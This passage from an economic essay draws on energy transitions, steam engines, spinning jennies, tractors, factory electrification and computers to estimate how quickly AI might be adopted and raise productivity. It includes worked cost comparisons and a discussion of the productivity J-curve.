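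Grubler and colleagues replied to an earlier article by Sovacool that used the same cases. They objected that historians usually stop measuring at 50%, and that stopping at 25% halves the measured time. They therefore doubled Sovacool's figures, left out Brazil and Kuwait, and got a range of 6 to 32 years.

The right correction is much smaller on a logistic curve. Going from 1% to 25% takes 0.80 Δt and going from 1% to 50% takes 1.05 Δt, so the lower threshold shortens the time by about a quarter. Dividing Sovacool's figures by 0.80 gives a Δt of about 4 to 20 years for the same cases. Grubler and colleagues compare these cases with transitions in twentieth-century western Europe that took 47 to 69 years, and the choice of threshold explains little of that gap.

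Their objection that Sovacool mixed stocks with flows is stronger. A stock is everything in use, such as all the cars on the road, and a flow is what people add in a period, such as this year's sales. Flex-fuel cars, which run on any mix of petrol and ethanol, made up 90% of new cars sold in Brazil in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, when the Brazilian ethanol they burned supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Catalytic converters show the same delay in the United States. Every new car had one within a year of regulations requiring them, but converters took 10 years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98%.

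Forecasters of AI can easily confuse a flow with a stock. AI's share of all software in use (a stock) will lag behind its share of the software written this year (a flow) for as long as companies keep their old programs.

Most of the gap between the two sides comes from which cases they chose. Indonesia gave households a free stove and their first cylinder of gas, and cut the subsidy on the kerosene they had been using. Denmark already had pipes carrying heat from oil-fired plants to homes. Kuwait had few people and one of the world's largest oilfields. These fast transitions mostly involved proven products that fitted into existing systems, in small markets or with strong government support. India also tried to change how households cook, without comparable success, but collections of fast transitions rarely include such failures.

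France is harder to dismiss because nuclear power rose from 4% of its electricity in 1970 to almost 40% in 1982, in a large economy and with a difficult technology. But France had unusual advantages. A single state-owned utility built reactors to standard designs under a central plan, and the electricity reached customers through the existing grid. The case shows that a rich country can rebuild one part of its energy system in about a decade if the government commits to it.

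Sovacool concludes that both camps are partly right, because the speed of a transition often depends on what researchers count and when they start counting. Oil took about 80 years to reach 25% of American energy, but most of that growth, from 2.4% to 24%, happened between 1900 and 1925. Oil's rise also consisted of many smaller transitions, including cars replacing horses, diesels replacing steam locomotives and oil furnaces replacing coal stoves. Each of these could be quick even though the whole transition took most of a century.

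### The ladder from 12 to 80 years

Grubler and colleagues arrange transitions by how much has to change at once. Their examples come from transport in the United States and the Soviet Union:

| What changes | Example | Δt, United States | Δt, Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technology on existing infrastructure | Replacing steam locomotives | 12 years | 13 years |
| An upgrade to existing infrastructure | Preservative-treated sleepers (US), electrified track (USSR) | 26 years | 27 years |
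| A new network | Length of railway | 54 years | 37 and 44 years, in two waves |
| A system of systems | Length of all railways, roads, waterways and airways | 80 years | 80 years |

A new locomotive can run on existing track the day it arrives, but a new railway needs land, bridges, stations and trained staff, and much of it earns little until the line connects places people want to reach. A whole transport system also needs towns and businesses to reorganize around it.

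The two countries had opposite economic systems but took similar amounts of time, which suggests that the size of the job matters more than who directs it. But this is a small set of examples from one sector. Also, track length, unlike market share, has no natural ceiling, so researchers can identify its final level only after growth has stopped. A forecaster can rely more on the order of the steps than on the exact years, and other evidence supports that order. Grubler and colleagues compared technologies as different as refineries, jet aircraft and light bulbs, and found that those that ended up larger relative to the energy system also took longer to grow.

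### The years before take-off

Δt leaves out the formative phase before a technology takes off, when makers and early customers try it on a small scale and find out what it is good for. Grubler and colleagues cite a study of 16 energy technologies by Nuno Bento and Charlie Wilson, who found that this phase lasted 22 years on average, measured from the first two consecutive years of sales until 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and a new method of oil refining were faster, probably because they emerged around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their patents.

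For quick replacements, the formative phase can be longer than the transition itself. A technology with a Δt of 12 years needs about 4 years to go from 2.5% to 10% and another 12 to reach 90%. Adding an average formative phase brings the total time from first sale to 90% to 38 years.

It is often unclear when the formative phase began. According to Sovacool, Brazil's switch to flex-fuel cars took one year counting from the start of the national programme, more than 20 from the invention of the flex-fuel car, almost 30 from the first ethanol programme, and more than 80 from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. AI's formative phase could likewise be dated from the first neural networks in the 1950s, the first commercial language models, or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

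Countries that adopt later usually move faster because they can copy what worked for the pioneers and buy a cheaper, better product. They also have less old equipment to protect. England, the pioneer of coal, gave it up later and more slowly than southern European countries that had never relied on it as heavily.

Late adopters often stop at a lower level, though. Americans bought more and more cars throughout the twentieth century. Japanese car ownership took off only in the 1950s and grew over a few decades, but in the 1990s it was only slightly higher per person than in the United States in the 1930s. The time a late adopter takes is therefore a poor guide to how long the first country will need, and the late adopter may be going through a smaller change.

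### Whether adoption is speeding up

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and this adoption lag has been shorter for newer technologies. The adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to reach a country, whereas Δt measures how long it then takes to spread.

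Lags differ greatly between technologies. *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018), a blog post, quotes average lags of 130 years for spinning machines (invented in 1779), 110 years for steamships (1788) and 29 years for synthetic fibre (1931). This shortening may be partly an artefact of when the records ended. Synthetic fibre had not existed for 130 years by then, so no country could have shown a lag that long. However, Comin and colleagues found that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which extends the work to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, also finds that lags have declined.

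A technology can reach a country early without being widely used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin and the economist Martí Mestieri separate the date a technology reaches a country from how much people there use it. The delay before technologies reach poor countries has been shrinking relative to rich ones, but poor countries have fallen further behind in how much they use them. In the newer estimates, developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

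Later fuels did not gain world share any faster than earlier ones. By Smil's dates, coal took 35 years to go from 5% to 25%, oil took 40 and natural gas took 55. The likely reason is that the world used about 20 times as much fossil energy in 2012 as in the 1890s, so each new fuel had to supply far more energy to gain the same share. Knowledge and goods now cross borders much faster than they did in 1800, but mines, pipelines and power stations still take years to build. Forecasters who cite shorter lags as evidence that AI will spread fast are therefore assuming that AI needs little new construction.

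### Twelve years or eighty

A forecaster could take a Δt of either 12 or 80 years from the history of American transport. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the choice between them changes the forecast. Suppose AI does 1% of some kind of work today and will eventually do all of it. With a Δt of 12 years, it does 28% after ten years and half after about 13. With a Δt of 80 years, it does less than 2% after ten years and half after 84.

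Early growth has misled people before, so it may not settle which curve a transition is following, even though the fast curve is at 2.9% after only three years and the slow one is at 1.2%. Grubler and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that new energy technologies grow by about 26% a year for two decades, until they supply around 1% of the world's energy, and then slow down. Anyone who fitted a logistic curve to that early growth would get a Δt of about 20 years, much shorter than the worldwide Δt for coal, oil or gas.

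Forecasters therefore have to choose their comparison cases with care, and the energy record suggests some rules:

- Decide what has to change before looking up any durations. If workers can use AI within their present jobs and software, replacing locomotives is a fair comparison. If firms have to reorganize around it, the building of a network is closer.
- Use the same start, finish and final share for every case. Convert 25% and 50% thresholds with the formula, and try more than one final share when nobody knows the real one.
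- Compare stocks with stocks. Sales, new subscriptions and new projects always change faster than everything in use.
- Add the formative phase if the technology is still in it, and leave it out if take-off has already happened.
- Compare pioneers with pioneers and large markets with large markets. Dutch gas is a weak guide to the world's energy, and one software company is a weak guide to all office work.
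- Include technologies that stalled or failed. Whale oil never became a major source of British lighting, and a sample made up only of winners would leave it out.

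## Finding when the machine becomes cheaper than the worker

American farmers could buy a petrol tractor in 1910, yet most still had none in 1945. A transition time measures how fast buyers switched once they had started, but it doesn't explain a wait like that. Often the simpler explanation is that the machine would not yet have saved the buyer money, though economists have blamed such delays on ignorance, habit and lack of credit.

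### The adoption rule

A buyer who only wants to save money should get the machine when

yearly capital cost + fuel + attendance + repairs < yearly cost of the muscle or water power it replaces

Attendance means the wages of the people who run the machine. Capital cost is the interest on the purchase price plus the value the machine loses over the year. The purchase price has to include installation. For engines sold between 1800 and 1870, *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* adds the cost of the labour to install the engine and the cost of the building that housed it.

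A machine loses value as it wears out and as better or cheaper ones come on the market. If a machine costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5% and wear takes 10% of its value each year, owning it costs $150 a year. If the price of new machines also falls by 10% a year, the owner loses another $90, and the yearly cost rises to $240. Buyers therefore have a reason to wait when progress is fast.

Fuel prices, wages and hours of use differ between buyers, so a machine becomes cheaper than a worker for some buyers before others. This is part of the reason adoption follows an S-curve.

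### Steam against horses and water

The main obstacle for early steam engines was how much coal they burned. Writing for VoxEU, the economic historian Robert Allen says engines used 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and only 2 pounds in the mid-nineteenth. A 20-horsepower engine running 3,000 hours a year would burn about 1,200 tons at the first rate and about 54 at the second. If coal cost ten shillings a ton, the yearly fuel bill would fall from roughly £600 to £27. At the second rate, an engine no longer had to be beside a coal mine.

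*The Cost of Alternative Power Sources in the Late Eighteenth Century* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) finds that Newcomen's engine soon proved cheaper than horses but could not match the very low running costs of water and wind. Water long remained cheaper for most users because a mill owner who had paid for the wheel, dam and channel had no fuel to buy.

Good sites for water power were limited, a dry summer could stop the wheel, and the mill had to be on the river. Scientific American's *Water and Steam*, written when flour millers were still choosing between the two, called water power "undoubtedly much cheaper" but noted that steam mills in the city were succeeding even with grain from the districts where the water mills stood. A complete comparison therefore has to include the costs of a poor location.

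James Watt's patents expired in 1800, and the engine business became far more competitive. But engines improved little between 1800 and about 1840, and their capital cost did not fall, according to Crafts's *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). Owners then converted many engines to work at higher pressure, and by the mid-1850s the price of steam power to the user had roughly halved, an estimate Crafts takes from the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann. Crafts concludes that steam realised its potential only with high-pressure engines, and that it had its greatest effect on growth about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

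The old sources of power were also improving. Visualizing Energy's *The price of power in the United Kingdom, 1300-2000* attributes a fall in the price of power in the mid-seventeenth century, before steam engines existed, to the breeding of stronger and more efficient horses.

Historians may have underestimated how widely steam had spread by 1870. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2025) presents a census of power installations in Suffolk and disputes the view that few users outside cotton and mining had adopted steam. Suffolk is only one county, but it was a farming county with little industry, so on the usual account it should have had few engines.

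### Allen's thesis: high wages and cheap coal

If the choice between a machine and a worker depends on local prices, the same machine can be profitable in one country and unprofitable in another. Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* uses this to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. British wages were unusually high and coal was unusually cheap, so machines that replaced labour with coal or capital became profitable there first, which also made them worth developing there.

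The same logic applies to pottery kilns, even though no new invention was involved. Because fuel was far cheaper in England than in China, English potters built cheap kilns that let most of the heat escape through a hole in the top, while Chinese potters built expensive ones that drew the hot air through one chamber after another.

Allen's main case is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine from the 1760s that spun several threads at once. An English exile brought one to France in 1771, and the French government promoted it. By the late 1780s England had more than 20,000 jennies and France had 900. The government also backed an English-style ironworks in Burgundy, which had enough capital and experienced English engineers but failed because French coal cost too much. British engineers later reduced the machines' use of every input, including coal, and by the mid-nineteenth century the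 machines were also profitable in countries with expensive energy or cheap labour.

*Explaining the First Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2010) examines Allen's estimates of the return on a spinning jenny around 1780, which were 38% a year in England, 2.5% in France and −5.2% in India. Allen assumed that investors would require 15%. The French result depends heavily on the machine's price, since a jenny bought at the English price would have been profitable even at French wages, while the French price would have made it unprofitable even at English wages. The result also depends on how much the jenny was used. Allen assumed the equivalent of 100 full days a year, but at 150 days the French return rises to 18%, above the required 15%.

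Crafts also calculates that the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves built it. The adoption rule can help predict when people will buy an existing machine, but it is much less useful for predicting when someone will invent one.

### The dispute over British wages

Several historians have since disputed the wage figures. Stephenson (2017), in *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, found that the standard series for London builders came from contractors' bills to their customers. The contractors kept part of that money, so the men received perhaps 25% less than the bills showed. In *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770* (2018), Stephenson argued that unskilled pay was in many cases little more than half the accepted figure.

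In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider (2019) collected more than 2,500 observations of hand spinners' earnings. Most spinners produced less than half a pound of yarn a day, whereas Allen had assumed a pound for a full day's work. They barely earned enough to support themselves, and their pay did not rise in the eighteenth century. Humphries and Schneider therefore conclude that spinners' pay cannot explain why spinning was mechanized.

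Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that nobody knows how many hours these women worked, so low daily earnings could mean low pay or a short day. Much of the evidence on output came from spinning schools and poor relief, whose spinners were beginners or women who could not support themselves. The evidence included only one commercial business, where each worker spun more than ten pounds of yarn a week. Humphries and Schneider, in *Wages at the wheel*, rejected the reply as ahistorical, and the argument is not settled.

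Part of the disagreement over spinners' earnings may not matter for the adoption rule. Merchants generally paid spinners by the pound of yarn, not by the day. If a woman earned half as much as Allen thought because she spun half as much, each pound cost the merchant the same, so a jenny saved as much money. Allen's reply quotes a cost of 9 pence for spinning a pound of coarse cotton in 1760. More prices like that would help more to settle the question than more figures for daily earnings.

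Crafts's calculations also show that Allen's thesis can hold even if he overstated spinners' wages. The jenny would still have earned the required 15% in England at 60% of the wage Allen used, so it would have paid even if spinners' true pay was 25% below his figure, as Stephenson found for builders. If their pay was half Allen's figure, the jenny would have paid only for owners who used it more than he assumed.

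Another objection is that mechanization may have raised wages, as well as high wages encouraging mechanization. Rota and Weisdorf, in *Italy and the Industrial Revolution*, compared rural workers in stable jobs and found that English labour cost only 10% more than Italian in 1650 but 150% more in 1800. Much of that gap opened as the machines were arriving. Prices do seem to have determined where existing machines spread, as the Burgundy ironworks suggests, but the claim that high wages caused their invention is less well supported.

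### Tractors, wages and quality

Economists have better records for the tractor. Adjusted for inflation, the average tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far more of them in the later decades. One study of the Corn Belt concluded that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether farmers had been slow to adopt tractors at all. In their model, farmers rent the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year, and ignorance, habit or lack of credit never delays them. Tractors and horses are close but imperfect substitutes, and horses need more labour. Manuelli and Seshadri then fed the model actual prices, wages, interest rates and running costs from 1910 to 1960.

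The model reproduced the S-curve for tractors closely. Farm wages had stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950, so for years farmers had little reason to save labour. Tractors were also improving. An index of their quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, which means that a farmer in 1950 got a much better machine for a similar price. Manuelli and Seshadri reran the model with one influence at a time frozen:

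| Frozen at its 1910 level | Predicted number of tractors |
|---|---|
| Farm wages | About 30% too low in the late 1950s |
| Tractor quality | Far too low, above all after 1940 |
| Price of horses | Hardly changed |

Some of the model's values were set to match the farms of 1910 and 1960, and productivity was adjusted every year to match farm output, so the real test is the timing of the change between those years. The model matches the timing for tractors, but its horses disappear too fast after 1940. It shows that costs alone could have produced the slow start, but it does not rule out effects from credit and information.

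*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) gives more weight to the tractor's rival, the horse. As tractors spread, the price of horses fell, and by 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 value in real terms. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed, which pushed down crop prices and made the remaining horses cheaper to keep. Farmers in the South, where few had tractors, could buy horses cheaply partly because northern farms and cities no longer wanted them. The last line of the table may seem to contradict this because it covers only the purchase price, while the paper's argument also includes feed, a much larger expense.

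They also found that having a bigger farm made a farmer more likely to own a tractor, and that owning a tractor led farmers to farm more land. A forecaster who treats farm size as fixed will therefore underestimate how many farms can use a tractor. Small farms could also spread the cost of a tractor by using it to do paid work for neighbours. Around 1920, at least 40% of tractors were used for some work of this kind.

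Across US states, larger farms explained about 8% of the tractor's spread between 1920 and 1960, and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explained another 22%. Most of the rest was associated with the passage of time, which includes better machines and better information. The improvements were often small. Better air filters kept engines from losing power within a year, and rubber tyres let tractors haul loads on roads. The Farmall of 1924 could work between rows of growing crops. Gross finds in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that tractors spread quickly in the few jobs they could do at first, and spread more widely only as they became able to do other jobs. In 1940, four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

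Investment shifted much sooner. Horses supplied only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers added by the mid-1920s, although they still made up most of the power in use. Breeders had seen what was coming and raised far fewer foals. (What became of the horses is a matter for the history of jobs.)

Diesel locomotives also spread long after they were invented. An American firm built the first in 1924, but railroads only began replacing steam in the 1940s, and the change took twelve years. Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that railroads switched for the same two reasons: the diesel had improved, and wages had risen for the crews it replaced.

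### The rule for AI

A firm usually pays for AI by subscription or by the run, meaning one attempt by a model at a task. The price covers electricity and a share of the chips and training, so the firm pays for capital and fuel together, and the AI company bears the risk that its equipment will go out of date. The labor of tending a steam engine is replaced by the time people spend checking the model's work. The largest new cost is failure, which is harder to notice than a steam engine's breakdown because a model can return a wrong answer that looks finished.

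The formula for hours saved, *pH* − *c*, left out the price of a run and the errors that nobody catches. With those added, and for a task that a person would do for *W* dollars, AI is cheaper when

*P* + *wc* + *qW* + *uL* < *W*

*P* is the price of a run, *c* is the checking time in hours and *w* is the checker's hourly pay. The checker rejects a share *q* of the results, and a person then redoes those tasks from scratch. A share *u* of the results contain errors that the checker misses, and each such result costs the firm *L* on average. The left side is the cost per accepted task, excluding the cost of reorganizing work around AI, which can be much larger.

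Suppose a task takes an hour of a person's time, which costs $50. Running the AI costs $3, checking its work takes 15 minutes ($12.50), and people redo 20% of the tasks by hand ($10 per task on average). If the checker misses nothing, each accepted task costs $25.50, about half the cost of having a person do it. The AI stops being cheaper when checking takes about 44 minutes.

The run is the smallest of the three costs, so making it free would save only $3, while halving the failures would save $5. The price of AI alone is therefore the wrong measure for forecasting a task like this, much as the price of a tractor did not explain its sales.

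Missed errors can cost more than AI saves. If one result in a hundred contains a missed error that costs $2,000, this adds an average of $20 to the cost of each task and nearly eliminates the saving. At two in a hundred, the worker is cheaper. This is one reason AI can be cheaper than a worker for a first draft but not for the final version of the same document.

Better reliability also lets a firm pay much more for each run. OpenAI's estimated success rates were 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October. If a research task takes a worker three hours at $50 an hour, and checking the AI's output takes half an hour, AI would have saved money in March only if a run cost less than $9.50. By October the limit would have been $44. The limit rose more than fourfold when the success rate doubled because the cost of checking stayed the same.

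Instead of redoing a failed task by hand, a firm can run the model again. In the $50 example, if every attempt had the same 80% chance of success, the cost per accepted task would fall to about $19. But real failures tend to cluster on the same tasks. In the simulated office of Barres and colleagues, the best agent completed 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 50% all three times. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, it would have completed only about 10% all three times. Some tasks were consistently easy for the agent and others consistently hard, so a second attempt at a failed task succeeds less often than the 80% assumed above.

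### Falling prices and rising bills

Early studies of whether AI would save firms money quickly became outdated. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) estimated that American firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the wages they paid for visual tasks, such as inspecting goods. In one example, a bakery had five bakers who spent about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year in wages, less than it would cost to build and run. The study used the same adoption rule, and its method was sound, but it assumed that somebody had to adapt a system to each job. A firm can now often use a general model that it already pays for. The 23% estimate reflects costs at the time and should not be used in a forecast made today.

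The price of a run is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token, so it can rise even as tokens get cheaper. An agent that reads files, tests its work and tries again uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers once. If the price per token falls by 80% while the agent uses ten times as many tokens, the run costs twice as much. The higher price may still be worth paying if the agent now completes tasks it used to fail.

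A video that the Washington Examiner ran in July 2026 with Rinehart's *The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace* described growing concern in the technology industry that AI's costs had risen more than anticipated, and resulting doubts about large-scale automation. A rising total bill is weak evidence for those doubts, because it may only mean that people are using AI more. If a firm's monthly bill rises from $10,000 to $30,000 while the number of accepted tasks grows from 2,000 to 10,000, its AI cost per accepted task falls from $5 to $3, not counting the checkers' time. Few outsiders can calculate this cost, since firms rarely publish how many results they accept.

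Today's AI prices may not last either. In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of the Fordson tractor from $625 to $395, and about two-thirds of American tractor makers left the business between 1921 and 1924. By 1929 a handful of large equipment firms had 96% of the market for wheeled tractors. They barely lowered their prices during the Depression, so tractors became more expensive in real terms and, by Olmstead and Rhode's account, spread more slowly. A forecaster can allow for something similar in AI by calculating how high the price could go before people became cheaper again. In the $50 example that price is $27.50 a run, about nine times the current one, but where AI is only slightly cheaper than a worker, a small increase would make the worker cheaper.

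## Adding the other investment that a new technology needs

The adoption rule compares a machine with the worker or horse it replaces, one task at a time. It leaves out the other investment needed to make the machine useful, which economists call complementary investment. For coal and oil, this mostly meant building infrastructure. The harder part of adopting electricity in factories was changing how people worked, and the same is probably true of AI.

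### Canals, pipelines and filling stations

A cheap steam engine was useless to a mill that couldn't get coal. Moving coal by road was expensive, so mine owners and investors dug canals. The Bridgewater Canal reached Manchester in the 1760s and roughly halved the price of coal there. Railways came later and cost far more. Crafts finds that steam contributed appreciably to British growth only in the railway age, after 1830. He also finds that railways had very little effect on where businesses located, because the economy had already adapted to canals.

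Oil needed a network too. In the 1860s, Pennsylvania's teamsters hauled it to the railway in barrels, until Samuel Van Syckel laid a working pipeline in 1865. Decades later, the first motorists bought petrol in cans from general stores and drove on roads made for horses. These were poor substitutes for filling stations and paved highways, but they let the first buyers start before the full network existed. A forecaster therefore needs to know the minimum infrastructure a technology can run on, as well as what it needs to reach its full potential.

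Steam changed little inside the factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that manufacturers who replaced a water wheel with a steam engine kept distributing power in the same way. Electricity eventually changed the whole building, and historians have documented that change better than any other switch between power sources.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory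 stopped.

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Most replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Switching to a motor made sense for small workshops and for mills that could get cheap hydroelectric power by wire, but a large factory could still run more cheaply on steam.

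During the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting. A manager could switch off one department and leave the others running. Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

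The next step was unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine. Anyone comparing only the cost of power would have seen little reason to adopt it. Each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive, and installation usually cost somewhat more. The gains came instead from a better layout, because managers could place machines in the order of the work and run overhead cranes where the shafts had been. The U.S. Government Printing Office added 40 presses in the same floor space.

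In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power. These figures may be too high, because satisfied owners were probably the most likely to speak at engineering meetings. But even a tenth of the gain would have been worth more than the fuel saving.

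Once there were no heavy shafts to hold up, builders could also make factories lighter and put everything on one floor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how materials in these plants moved in a line from machine to machine, faster and with fewer interruptions.

### Why the gain came only in the 1920s

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Although electricity's share doubled between 1909 and 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the capital and labor used) rose by only 0.2% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it rose by 5.3% a year. A forecast of productivity based on electricity's share would have placed much of the gain a decade too early.

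One cause of the delay was the supply of power. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Utilities then built large central stations and longer lines, and the real price of their electricity fell after about 1914. By 1919 they supplied 57% of factories' motor capacity. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

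David and Wright give most weight to the old factories. Plants with shafts and belts still worked, and replacing them early would have lost their owners money, so many firms waited until they needed new plants. They built many in the 1920s. Labor had also become more expensive. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers a new reason to reorganize just as cheap power and suitable machines became available.

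In 1990 the economist Paul David used this history to explain a puzzle about computers. Robert Solow, another economist, had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said much the same about electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David's article *The Dynamo and the Computer* notes that only 3% of homes had electric light by 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb.

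Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon. He estimates that computers and communications equipment contributed more to growth before 1995 than steam or electricity did in their early days.

Other critics doubt how much of the 1920s boom came from electricity. In *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) re-estimated productivity in 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941. They found that growth was slower than in earlier studies and spread widely across industries. An earlier version, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015), says this spread is consistent with many different sources of innovation. David and Wright found a similar spread in the 1920s, when productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, but they took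 it as a sign of a common cause.

The spread across industries alone doesn't show that electricity caused the boom, since higher wages affected every industry too. Stronger evidence is that industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital. In a regression that Crafts cites, unit drive accounts for a little under half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s. Electricity probably mattered a great deal, but the date of the boom also depended on a war and an immigration law. The forty years from the first motors to the boom are therefore a poor guide to how long other technologies will take.

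Britain and Japan electrified their factories in less time than the United States. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as America's. Japan's factories were more electrified than America's by 1930. Both countries could copy layouts that American firms had taken decades to work out. Firms adopting AI may similarly be able to copy one another once some of them have found arrangements that work.

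### The productivity J-curve

Firms pay for reorganization well before it brings in any money, and official statistics mostly don't count this spending as investment. When a firm buys a computer, statisticians record an investment, but when it pays its own staff to redesign a process, they usually record only the wages. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this makes productivity look too low in a technology's early years and too high later.

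Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign its work around AI. In the third year all 100 are back in production, using a better process. The table leaves out the price of the AI and values the redesign at the goods those ten workers would otherwise have made:

| Year | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the investment |
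|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $10.8 million | none | $108,000 | $108,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, stays there for a year and then jumps by 20%. The fall is a measurement error, because the ten workers were producing something useful that nobody counted. The later figure is too high because the firm now has a $2 million asset missing from its recorded inputs. If the asset has to earn 20% a year to cover interest and wear, $400,000 of the extra $800,000 is a return on that investment. The true gain in productivity since year 0 is then about 4%, not the measured 8%.

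Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated in 2021 that counting the unrecorded investment that accompanies computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. They inferred this investment from share prices. When a firm's market value rose by more than its recorded investment, they took the difference as a sign of unrecorded assets that came with it. Applying this method to AI now is risky because, if investors are too optimistic, it will count the inflated part of share prices as investment in reorganization.

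People can also use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure, since a technology that never pays off may begin with the same dip. Direct evidence of what firms are doing is therefore needed. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Plants that adopted AI for production did worse at first, and mismeasurement was only part of the reason. Unfinished goods piled up, and the plants bought robots and cut jobs. The Census Bureau's version of the paper reports that profits suffered too. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average, so the average return for all adopters was probably lower than the survivors' results suggest. The data predate today's general-purpose models.

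### How long computers took

Computers are a closer precedent for AI than electric motors are. In a research note dated 1 July 2026, Elsie Peng, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimated how long computers took to raise productivity. Two news articles describe the note in detail: *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”* (Zhao 赵), whose Chinese title refers to the lag between innovation and a productivity boom.

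Peng compared American industries that invested different amounts in information and communications technology. When the technology's share of an industry's capital stock rose by one percentage point, productivity growth was slightly lower for the first four years. A gain became clear only after about eight years and peaked at around 0.6 percentage points around the twelfth year.

Each dollar of hardware also required at least $1.70 of intangible investment. About two-thirds of this went to software and databases, and the rest to reorganizing work. Firms increased their spending on reorganization only in the mid-1990s, a decade after they began using personal computers. The industries that spent the most on redesigning work eventually gained more than those that bought computers first or bought the most computers.

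Lichtenberg counts from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and estimates a clear effect around 2030 at the earliest, with a peak around 2034. That is probably too early if AI follows the same pattern as computers. Peng measures lags from the date of each investment, and firms kept buying computers long after the personal computer went on sale in 1981. American productivity accelerated about 15 years after 1981, and the same lag from 2022 would end in 2037. Investment in AI has also been far larger since 2025 than it was in 2022, so the lag has only just begun for most of it.

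There are reasons to expect AI to be quicker than the computer. Peng attributes part of the computer's delay to chips and telecommunications equipment, which stayed expensive through the 1980s, and part to technologies such as the internet that were worth little until many people used them. Zhao reports that the cost of using AI models has fallen much faster than the price of personal computers did, and that a firm can benefit from AI before its customers or competitors adopt it. But firms still have to reorganize, which is slow. The estimate of eight to twelve years also rests on a single case, the computer, so it is a starting point with a wide margin of error.

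### Data centres, chips and power

AI needs physical investment in data centres, the chips inside them and the electricity to run them. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* puts this capital spending at about $400 billion in 2025 and probably $700 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs expects a broader, worldwide measure to reach $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

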